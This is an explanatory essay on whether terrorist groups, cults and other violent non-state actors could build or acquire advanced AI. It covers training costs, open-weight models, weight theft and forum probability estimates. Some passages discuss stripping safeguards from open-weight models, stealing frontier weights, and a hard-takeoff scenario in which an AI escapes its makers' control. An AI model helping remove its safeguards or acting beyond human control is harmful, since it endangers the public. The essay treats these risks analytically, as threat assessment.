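# Could terrorist groups and other violent non-state actors develop advanced AI?

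## What it would mean for a violent group to develop advanced AI

A violent non-state actor is an organised group outside any government that uses violence to achieve its goals, such as a terrorist group, insurgency, militia or violent cult. Some people fear that such a group could build a very powerful AI system and use it to do harm on a much larger scale than it can now. The usual reply, called the capability argument, is that violent groups are unlikely to build advanced AI, even if they want to, because they lack the planning, talent and resources.

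Much of the disagreement over whether terrorists could develop AI comes from different meanings of "develop". It can mean downloading a finished AI model and retraining it on the speeches of a group's leaders, which one programmer could do. It can also mean training a new model to rival the best in the world, which takes a company months, a large staff and a vast number of chips. People on opposite sides may have these different projects in mind, in which case both can be right.

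Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) faced the same problem in *Existential Terrorism*, which asks whether terrorists could destroy humanity, including with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task. They reasoned that terrorists would find it hard to acquire if making it takes a massive data centre or extraordinary programming skill, but that acquisition would be more likely if it takes a laptop and a connection to the cloud. They didn't say which was the case because nobody knew how such a system would be made. That is still unknown, but there is good evidence on how companies make today's strongest models.

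### How developers make a large model

Unlike a conventional computer program, which is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, a modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions or trillions of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes training as a long series of small corrections. The model attempts a task, such as predicting the next piece of a text. The training software scores the attempt, works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, and makes them. After a huge number of repetitions, the model predicts text well, which requires it to learn much about the subjects the text covers.

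Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without understanding how it was made. It is hard to judge what violent groups could do mainly because advanced models are very hard to make but easy to copy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect an immense amount of data from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. In the next stage, pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Pre-training uses the most compute, which means both the computing work needed to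 train or run a model and the chips that supply it.

Later refinement, called post-training, needs less compute but much more labour. Staff train the base model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, then test it and repeat the process until it meets their specification. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT is a product built this way, and it includes several models.

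Training from scratch means going through the whole sequence to produce a new model's weights from data. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that this now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Adapting a model means training an existing one further for a new purpose, as a hospital might do by training a general model on radiological images. Adaptation costs a small fraction as much because someone else has already paid for the pre-training. Developers can also train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique known as distillation. It is cheap and can pass on a good deal of ability, but it needs a teacher that already exists, so distillation alone cannot produce a model that surpasses the best existing models.

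Besides money and chips, large projects depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing. In their reasoning about future technologies, Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the risk from terrorists much lower where dangerous use would require years of hands-on experience. Downloading a model does not provide this experience, and the model usually comes without full instructions for making another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

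### Where AI stands in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Frontier models become ordinary within about a year, so the longer a group took to match the frontier, the more capable its model would have to be.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models available to the public. Their ranking depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that Anthropic model, released in November, first of 74 on a general index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. A month earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a tie at the top of another index between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,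 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. All three companies keep these models' weights private and sell access to the models over the internet.

Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The best of these models come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by subject, and Mantell and Stewart report that it is six to seven months in cybersecurity.

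Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer. Even so, a violent group that cannot train a model can now obtain one that would have been among the world's best in the summer. The concern that such groups could have advanced AI therefore remains even if they cannot build it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a concept note from a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, defines it similarly, but usage varies a great deal. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, a standard that no single person meets. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that AI be as good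 as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's newest models "almost" meet this standard.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. A forecast about terrorists and AGI is therefore hard to assess unless the forecaster says what they mean by AGI.

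### Five levels of development

A group needs only a phone and an account to use a public chatbot, and it develops nothing at this level. The company that runs the chatbot keeps the model's weights, and it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close the account. Most of what researchers have documented about violent groups and AI is at or near this level.

To adapt an open-weight model, a group needs a downloaded copy, some computing power, a set of examples and someone who can program, none of which is scarce. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face on a single day in May, and assesses that even a mediocre software developer could turn one into an extremist chatbot. Once the group has downloaded a model, no company controls how the group uses it. According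 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The adapted model is new, but its general ability still comes largely from the work of whoever trained the original.

To steal a frontier model, a group would have to break into a well-defended company or get help from someone inside it, and would then need enough computers to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at AI data centres may not hold against the most capable attackers. The group would get the finished model without the means to make the next one, so any advantage would fade quickly. Several of the flagship open-weight models in Raschka's comparison came out roughly two to six months after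 a closed model had reached the same score. At that pace, anyone could download a model as good as a stolen commercial one within about half a year of the commercial model's release. The advantage would last longer if the owner had not yet released the stolen model.

Training a model near the frontier takes data, chips, electricity, experienced staff, money on the scale of a large company, and months without interruption. As an article in War on the Rocks argues, advancing the fundamental capabilities of AI requires expensive computing that states or large firms generally control. A violent group would have to buy or rent that computing power without its suppliers or the police noticing, or find a protector willing to allow it.

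To be the first to build AGI, a group would need all of this and a lead over every company now trying. If Huang and Brockman are right, someone else has already built it. Under Aguirre's stricter definition, AGI may not exist yet, but the group would have to start from nothing and overtake the leading AI companies. That would change only if someone discovered a way to build AGI with far fewer resources, such as the laptop in Kallenborn and Ackerman's example, and the strongest models of 2026 were not built on laptops.

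Kallenborn and Ackerman raise the possibility that superintelligence might need a huge data centre, but that a computer scientist with access to one could build it easily. A group would then need only one radicalised insider, and its own lack of money would hardly matter. They also point out that a technology nobody has invented poses no risk, and that the risk rises once somebody invents it and the knowledge spreads. Trying to develop AGI first is thus the least promising way for a violent group to get it. The group could wait for others to develop it and then copy, steal or download it.

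### The actors

"Terrorists" is as loose a word as "develop". A lone attacker isn't a group, but is included here because AI may help most the people who have nobody else to ask. CSIS notes that the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from radicalised individuals and small cells, and less from disciplined hierarchies. Such people can use a chatbot, and some could adapt a model. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a trade-off between intent and capacity. Among eight billion people, a few individuals almost certainly want destruction on the largest scale, while a group needs a shared belief to keep it committed to such a goal, and few beliefs can do that. But individuals have much less capacity than groups, so the people with the most extreme goals will tend to be the least able to carry them out.

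A small cell can divide the work among several people and pool their savings, but it is also more exposed. CSIS observes that extensive experimenting makes a group easier for intelligence services to watch and infiltrate, and training a model requires a lot of it.

A wealthy cult has premises and obedient members, some well educated, and it may enjoy the legal protection of a religion. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement that failed to win seats in parliament, turned to violence, sought several kinds of unconventional weapon, and killed thirteen people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. A cult of this type resembles a private research organisation more closely than any other actor outside government control does, so Aum Shinrikyo's record deserves close study.

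An insurgency that holds territory has advantages over a cell in hiding because it can tax the population, occupy buildings and put people to work in the open. But an enemy can bomb its fixed positions, and land alone does not provide advanced chips or the steady electricity that a data centre needs.

A group with a state sponsor, meaning a government that gives it money, weapons, training, shelter or technology, can avoid some of these difficulties. According to CSIS, Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement backed by Iran, has incorporated drones, precision-guided munitions and information operations into its campaigns. It did not have to invent them. What a sponsored group can do depends less on its own talent and more on what its sponsor has and how much of that the sponsor will trust it with.

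A sanctioned state is not a violent non-state actor, though debates about "rogue actors" often conflate the two. "Rogue state" is a contested label for a government that defies international rules and is under heavy sanctions; North Korea and Iran are the usual examples. Such a government has ministries, universities, a tax base and borders that foreign police cannot cross, but sanctions restrict its access to chips. If a state with these resources cannot train a model near the frontier, a cell or a cult has little prospect of doing so. A state that succeeded might one day give its model to groups it sponsors, which could never have made one themselves.

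## The capability argument and the replies to it

The capability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building AGI takes years of steady planning, rare technical talent and a great deal of capital.
2. Violent non-state actors lack these things.
3. Better-placed developers are far ahead.
4. Violent non-state actors are therefore unlikely to build AGI, and even less likely to build it first.

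The claim that a violent non-state group is unlikely to build advanced AI needs different support from the claim that it is unlikely to build it first. AI companies' lead hardly matters if the group lacks the means altogether. A group that has the means is unlikely to build advanced AI before the companies do, given their lead, but it could still do so later.

The argument also does not settle whether violent groups will use AI that others have built, though few experts doubt that they will. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a United Nations survey that asked 27 experts whether terrorists would misuse AI. Of these, 44% thought it very likely and the other 56% somewhat likely.

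### Evidence for the premises

Daniel Byman, who directs a terrorism research programme, and V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, give the fullest recent statement of the argument in the 2026 CSIS brief. They begin with the risks of failure. A company whose experiment fails loses money, while a terrorist group may expose its members, lose its hiding places and provoke a government to retaliate. Most groups therefore stay with methods they trust. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and any new technology would need some of the same scarce money and people.

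Many groups are also decentralised and split into factions, and few of their members are elite scientists or engineers. When these groups adopt new technology, it is usually something that businesses or governments have already proved. The Islamic State used social media and encrypted messaging better than many of its enemies did, largely because its younger members had grown up with them, but it invented neither. CSIS expects the same with AI. It thinks terrorists will probably depend almost entirely on products that anyone can buy or download, and will not build frontier systems themselves.

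This is an expert judgement about a pattern. The 80% figure measures what groups choose, so it is weaker evidence of what they could do if they tried. Still, a group that prefers guns is unlikely to start an AI laboratory, even if it could.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judged that in the near to medium term a direct attack on humanity's survival would probably take expertise and resources "far beyond a typical (or even state-sponsored) terrorist organisation". They add that advances in technology, including AI, may lower these barriers considerably. Kempkey and colleagues find that practical obstacles have mattered most in the past. Groups that knew how to build a weapon usually lacked the resources and organisation to turn a plan into an attack.

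*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, says frontier models are "currently too costly for most states to replicate". It counts only the United States and China as producers and treats every other country as dependent on them to some degree. A violent group would therefore have to fund something that most governments cannot afford, or find a much cheaper way to build it.

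The premise about talent is the most likely to weaken. CSIS notes that AI lets people with little training do work that once required experts, including programming. A group could therefore use AI in place of some of the experts it lacks. But AI companies can use the same help, and they have experienced staff to direct it and far more chips.

### The one-in-eight estimate

In April 2021, a writer using the name keti argued the opposite in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online forum post. Keti was concerned with the sort of person who becomes a mass shooter, someone willing to sacrifice a great deal to make others suffer, and argued that such a person could cause vastly more suffering with AGI.

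The post assumed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody else can catch up. Whoever controlled that AI could then establish a "singleton", a single power that rules the world unopposed. For a malicious person to do this, three things must be true:

- At least one malicious actor exists.
- At least one such actor gets the code for AGI.
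- At least one of those who have the code manages to take control of the world with it.

keti gave each condition a probability of 0.5, because each seemed "quite plausibly correct, and quite plausibly incorrect". The chance that all three hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 1 in 8.

The multiplication is sound if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The figures themselves have little support, since a condition that is plausibly true and plausibly false could have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 as well as 0.5. The capability argument offers a reason for much lower values, although the post's author could not see one. To take control of the world, the actor would need enough compute (which the post supposed could come from hijacked computers) and the skill to use it, and would have to work in secret and move faster than every company and government.

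The table shows how far the answer moves with the assumptions. All the values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions at 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 8 |
| A malicious actor certainly exists; the rest unchanged | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 4 |
| Taking control split into compute, skill, secrecy and speed, each at 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 64 |
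| A malicious actor certainly exists; 0.1 for getting the code; 0.01 for taking control | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |

Splitting a condition can also mislead. Dividing "taking control" into four parts and giving each 0.5 cuts its probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 16 without any new evidence. If 0.5 was right for the whole condition, the four parts must average about 0.84, and the overall probability stays at 1 in 8. The parts also depend on one another, since a group with the skill to run an AGI project is more likely to find the compute. Splitting is useful when it reveals an obstacle that the first estimate left out.

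One commenter on *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* estimated the odds of getting AGI through an acquaintance in the industry. The estimate had four steps: meeting the head of an AI company (1%), becoming a trusted ally over the years (0.5%), that company being the first to reach AGI (2%), and turning the trust into possession of the system (5%). The product is 1 in 20 million. The commenter thought total dedication might improve the odds to 1 in 10,000.

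Both calculations are about getting hold of AGI that someone else has made. A 1-in-8 chance of that would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that a violent group could develop AGI, so someone could accept both the estimate and the capability argument.

The estimate also applies only if there is a hard takeoff. If the chance of that were 1 in 10, the overall figure would fall to 1 in 80. So far no leading company has pulled far ahead of the others, and if Huang and Brockman are right that AGI has arrived, it has not given anyone control of the world. Without a hard takeoff, a thief with the code would be one of several competitors, probably with the fewest chips.

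### One exception among billions

keti replied to a challenge in the thread that there are eight billion people, and that one with enough motivation might be enough. The relevant probability is then that anyone succeeds, not that a particular person does. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The same commenter guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world were worth considering. If 300 people each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 3%. If each had a 1-in-20-million chance, that probability would be about 1 in 67,000.

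The commenter also guessed that 1% of people would act malevolently if they had AGI. That is 80 million people, and if each had a 1 in 20 million chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 98%. This result is absurd because the 1-in-20-million figure described somebody with a university education and contacts close to the leaders of the field. Almost all of the 80 million have a far smaller chance. The risk depends on how many people have both the motive and a real opportunity, and the size of the world's population is a poor guide to that number.

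The formula also assumes that people fail for separate reasons. If AGI takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, all 300 people fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody can build AGI without a large company's resources. Then the chance that a lone person builds it cannot exceed 5%, however many people try. The reply from large numbers is therefore strong for harm that one person could do alone but weak for projects that need a large organisation.

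Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the motive and the ability needed to cause mass destruction may be negatively correlated, which would also help explain why capable exceptions are rare. Somebody with the skill to do it probably has an advanced degree, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The exceptions become famous because they are so unusual. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who opposed modern technology, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been responsible for the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei's example of a skilled organisation is Aum Shinrikyo.

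Amodei fears that AI will break this link by giving an angry person of ordinary ability the skills of an expert. Even a very rare motive, he writes, "only has to materialize once". But he is describing people who rent a finished system. Those who can train a frontier model themselves still have good careers and much to lose, and they need many colleagues. An employee of a leading company who came to want mass harm would be a more serious exception. The commenter guessed that a malevolent member of the core development team would have up to a 50% chance of getting AGI.

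### Whether such people would have acted already

Another commenter argued that hardly anyone wants to cause as much suffering as possible and would make large sacrifices to do it. Citing two essays by the writer Gwern, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the commenter reasoned that such people would already have far better options than a mass shooting, yet nobody seems to take them.

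Someone else in the thread cited a US Department of Justice study of mass shooters. It found a combination of a violent and traumatic background, a short period of crisis and ready access to firearms. On this evidence, mass shooters rarely if ever set out to maximise suffering in the abstract. keti accepted the correction, but answered that there is almost no historical data on the most extreme motives, because individuals have rarely been able to do harm on a world scale.

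The lack of attacks does limit how common such people can be. But an attack requires someone to want mass harm, be capable of it and go through with it, and the lack of attacks does not show which of these was missing. If it was ability, the past is little reassurance about a future in which that ability is easy to acquire.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears is that an attack might take months of patient work even with AI to guide it, and most disturbed individuals may not have that patience. He considers this flimsy protection, since terrorists with an ideology often do work at their plans for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did. The need for patience is better protection against an attempt to build AGI, which would take even longer and might fail.

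### Motives and exceptional groups

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could lead a whole group, not just an individual, to seek the end of humanity or civilisation.

They call the first *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Aum Shinrikyo and an American group called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord held this belief. The danger comes from believers who think they must bring about the end themselves, though many are content to wait for it.

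*Extreme environmentalism* here means the view that humanity or its civilisation must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. Some of its followers, including Kaczynski, have sought only to end industrial society.

Negative utilitarianism holds that morality consists in reducing suffering. A strong version could imply that ending all human life is a kindness, because nobody would be left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the strong version.

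These motives also limit the means a group would choose. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened people, so it needed the planet to remain habitable. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be a poor choice for anyone who planned to survive, because it might kill them too.

Most violent groups do not want indiscriminate slaughter. They depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy, and Kempkey and colleagues note that such slaughter could turn those people against them. CSIS makes the same point even about the Islamic State. CSIS worries more about cults and people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and have no supporters to lose.

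But a group can want AGI without wanting to end the world. keti expected a terrorist group in control of AGI to make the political changes it wanted and perhaps do little harm after that. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry more about political aims, because many people in history have sought absolute power and a future leader of an extremist group might try to rule the world given the opportunity. So although groups rarely want human extinction, many may want AGI. But few have the ability to build it or the willingness to stake years of effort on the attempt.

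Kempkey and colleagues define expected harm as the rate of attempts times the rate of success times the severity of a successful attack. This separates motive, which mostly affects how often people try, from ability, which mostly affects how often they succeed. Expected harm can be high even when both rates are low if a successful attack would be severe enough, which is why CSIS recommends continued vigilance despite its doubts.

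Critics can also object that the capability argument describes typical groups, while the danger comes from unusual ones. CSIS concedes much of this. Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers and limited success in making weapons, and state support has long made groups more capable. The premise that violent groups lack planning, talent and capital is therefore too broad. A better premise would be that even the most capable violent groups known so far fall well short of what developing a frontier model requires.

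This narrower premise is still strong. To match frontier AI developers, a group would have to outdo most states as well as other violent groups, while governments were trying to destroy it. A group with an apocalyptic goal would also have fewer people to recruit from, because few skilled engineers share that goal.

### A cheap discovery

All of this assumes that AGI is expensive. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", describes an extreme version of the opposite possibility, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed for years. In this scenario, a small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

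Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper methods usually help the leaders too. In their model, the amount of computing an investment buys depends on the price of hardware, and the performance of the AI model trained with that computing depends on the efficiency of the training methods. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead again (the *performance effect*).

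The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $5 million in four years, though large companies would probably have much better models by then.

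In the basic model, everyone can use the new methods. A violent group that made a discovery and kept it secret would be an exception. But if the group had $1 million to spend and the leading company had $500 million, the discovery would have to cut the cost of a given level of performance 500-fold for the group to match the company. The cost of the image classifier fell about 200-fold in four years, and that took the whole field's work on both chips and methods. This comparison is rough because it is between different kinds of model.

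A cheap method of building AGI would remove the need for capital, but finding it would still take talent. AI companies employ many more researchers than any violent group and have strong commercial reasons to look for savings. An unknown extremist could discover the method first, since nobody knows what the cheapest route to AGI is, but a company or university is much more likely to do so. An extremist's best chance of building AGI would come later, after the method had spread.

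Pilz and colleagues also identify conditions that would help latecomers. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, so smaller developers catch up once further spending brings almost no improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Leading developers can also publish their models' weights.

The companies' lead is therefore much stronger evidence that violent groups won't develop advanced AI first than that they never will. It also gives limited protection against harm, because if a certain level of ability is enough to do great damage, a group that reaches it late may still be dangerous even though better models exist. Defenders could use those better models to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields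 where attack is much easier than defence.

### Malicious aims and loss of control

One of the best-known popular accounts of terrorists with advanced AI depends on a lucky discovery. In a 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban imagined ISIS with "a few genius engineers" working on AI, and Iran or North Korea making a key change to a system that suddenly became superintelligent. He called this the "Jafar Scenario", after the villain who gets hold of the genie in *Aladdin*.

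Urban thought this would certainly be bad, and reported that experts believed a malicious person with such a system could do horrific damage. But he wrote that most of them worried more that people rushing to be first, whatever their aims, would probably lose control of what they made, and that the outcome would then depend on the AI's goals. On this view, "bad humans" would have as much trouble containing a superintelligence as good ones. The passage is therefore weak evidence that experts in 2015 mainly feared deliberate misuse of AI by terrorists or hostile states.

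Later in the essay, Urban included terrorist organisations among the parties secretly working on AI, without giving an example. He argued that many innovative techniques needed little capital, so development could go on unobserved "in the nooks and crannies of society". That premise no longer holds for frontier models, which are now expensive to train.

If loss of control is the main danger, a violent group is dangerous for some of the same reasons as a careless company. The group might be more reckless, since terrorists could ignore guidance on safe design, as Kallenborn and Ackerman observe. keti thought that skipping safety work might even put a malicious developer ahead, but the time saved would make up for a shortage of chips and staff only if safety took up most of a company's effort. A group with political aims also needs a system that obeys it, so it would face the same control problem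 as the companies, with fewer people to work on it. Only a group that didn't care whether it survived could ignore that problem.

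## What the record of violent campaigns shows about planning

The capability argument depends on the assumption that violent groups cannot sustain the years of planning that advanced AI requires. The usual evidence is political scientists' finding that such groups rarely achieve their aims. But a group can plan well and still lose to a government, and some groups have carried out large operations that took years to prepare.

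### How often violent campaigns succeed

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 policy objectives among them and compared each with what had happened. He chose this list because it had not been compiled with victories in mind. Most of his colleagues thought terrorism was an effective way to force concessions from governments, but their evidence was largely a few famous victories.

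Three of the 42 (7%) succeeded. Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka from 1990.

Abrahms set scoring rules that favoured the groups. He counted partial successes as successes, and "limited" successes as neither successes nor failures. He also credited terrorism with every success, even if other factors, such as a peace process, had contributed. Counting limited successes as successes would raise the rate only to 17%. By comparison, the leading study of economic sanctions, which many scholars consider a weak tool, found that they worked 34% of the time.

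There were so few successes that judging one objective differently would move the rate to 5% or 10%. The pattern within the sample is more informative than the overall rate. Groups with territorial demands succeeded in three of eight cases, while groups that wanted to transform or destroy a society failed in all 22. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets never succeeded. Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people infer someone's purpose from the consequences of their actions. On this theory, a government whose citizens are being killed concludes that the group wants to destroy its society, whatever the group has demanded, and sees no point in making concessions.

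*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a report for the American research organisation RAND, used a much larger sample of 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with their members continuing the violence in other groups. The report sorted the other 268 by the main reason they ended. Of these, 114 moved into ordinary politics and 27 stopped because they had won. Police and intelligence services broke up another 107, and military force defeated 20.

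Those 27 victories are 10% of the 268 groups but 4% of the whole sample, so writers quote both figures. A group counts as victorious if the change it wanted took place, whether or not the group caused it. For example, some Armenian groups disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though they had played no part in the collapse.

RAND found that groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. None of the religious groups that had ended had won.

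Audrey Kurth Cronin, a specialist in strategy, built a separate database of 457 groups for her book *How Terrorism Ends*. Writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, she reports that about 5% had achieved their aims by their own standards. She also found that groups last about eight years on average. That average is longer than it takes to train a frontier model, though a few very long-lived groups probably raise it. The often-repeated claim that 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year dates from 1992, before anyone had compiled worldwide data.

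Erica Chenoweth believed in the strategic logic of armed resistance when she began comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns in 2006, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). She and Maria Stephan spent two years gathering data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. Violent campaigns succeeded 26% of the time and nonviolent ones 53%.

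The 26% success rate is far above the 4% to 7% in the studies of terrorist groups, probably because Stephan and Chenoweth included only major campaigns, so a movement needed a large following to enter their sample. Their figure is close to RAND's for groups of more than 10,000 members. In all four studies, most violent groups or campaigns did not achieve their aims, and RAND's comparison by size suggests that small groups do worst.

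### Why groups work against their own aims

A low success rate could mean only that governments are strong. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, makes a stronger case for poor planning by looking at how the groups behave. If they used violence as a means to political ends, they should drop methods that fail and take good offers when they get them. He lists seven common habits that do not fit this picture, which the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, summarised for a wider audience:

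- They attack civilians, although this does not win concessions.
- They do not wait to use terrorism until everything else has failed, and they seldom take opportunities to become peaceful political parties.
- They reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for.
- They keep changing their political programmes.
- They carry out most attacks anonymously, so the government cannot know whose demands to meet.
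- They often fight groups with the same programme more than they fight their common enemy.
- They carry on after years of failure, or after the original grievance has gone.

Abrahms quotes an al-Qaida strategist who complained that the organisation changed its targets so hastily that it was producing only "random chaos". He also reports that unknown attackers carried out 64% of the world's terrorist attacks after 1968, and three in four of those after September 2001.

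Abrahms argues that terrorists are rational people who mainly want close ties with the other members of their group. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern goes further and argues that terrorism is a way of finding company and status. In a sample of 1,100 Turkish terrorists, respondents were ten times more likely to say they had joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. In another study, of about 172 Islamist militants, nearly two-thirds had joined with friends or already had a long-standing friend in the group.

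This theory would explain much of the list. A group that won or made peace would have to disband, and its members would lose what they valued most. Rival groups compete for the same recruits, so they have reason to fight each other even when they share a programme. Gwern also collects evidence of poor management. Al-Qaida's Ayman al-Zawahiri criticised followers in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done, and members of Italy's Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on training or attacks.

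If this is right, an AI project would be an odd choice for most groups. It would offer years of technical work with no action, and the few people who could do that work would have little in common with the rest of the group.

People can join a violent group for company and still do good work. Many scientists care about status and like their colleagues, and their laboratories produce results because pay, promotion and reputation depend on results. Whether a violent group gets good work from such members depends on whether its leaders can reward it, and that varies between groups. Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) make a similar argument in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*. They think that leaders with political aims can behave in all seven of the puzzling ways because they also have to manage their followers. For instance, a leader may reject a compromise that would help the cause because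 accepting it would lose followers to a rival.

The dispute is about motives, and neither side has measured planning directly. The seven habits are good evidence that many groups choose their political strategy badly, but weaker evidence about whether a group can carry out a specific project once it has chosen one.

### Objections to judging planning by results

Abrahms warned that he measured only whether groups achieved their political aims, not whether their operations worked. He also left out intermediate gains such as publicity and support, which terrorism often brings. Cronin similarly distinguishes "outcome" goals, such as a new state, from "process" goals, which keep the campaign going. Most groups achieve some process goals, but very few achieve their outcome goals.

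Unlike winning a new state, training a model doesn't require a government or anyone else to concede. In that respect an AI project is closer to a process goal, the kind that violent groups have a better record of achieving.

Success rates also reflect both the quality of the plans and the strength of the opponents. Suppose that one group in five plans well, that well-planned campaigns succeed a third of the time, and that badly planned ones never do. The overall success rate would be about 7%, as in Abrahms's sample. It would also be 7% if every group planned well but governments were strong enough to defeat 93% of them. We can't tell from the success rate alone which case is real, and the two have very different implications for AI.

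It is also hard to decide who counts as a terrorist. In a published roundtable on Cronin's book (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), the historian Richard English questioned her definition of terrorism as violence that deliberately targets non-combatants. Several groups in her book, including Hezbollah and the Irish Republican Army, very often attacked soldiers. English also doubted whether movements as different as nineteenth-century Russian revolutionaries and a Philippine kidnapping gang have enough in common for an average across them to mean much.

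A study's result can depend on which groups are labeled terrorist. Abrahms's sample left out the Afghan Taliban because they were not on the State Department's list, and they later won the clearest victory of any such group this century.

Groups that win also tend to disappear from the data because they become governments. Jones and Libicki name the Irgun in Israel, EOKA in Cyprus and the National Liberation Front in Algeria as classic victors. All three had finished fighting by 1962, but the RAND data begin in 1968, after many of the successful revolts against colonial rule. Abrahms's list has a similar gap because it would not include a group that had won and stopped fighting before 2001. Starting the data earlier would probably raise the success rate, though it would also add failed revolts.

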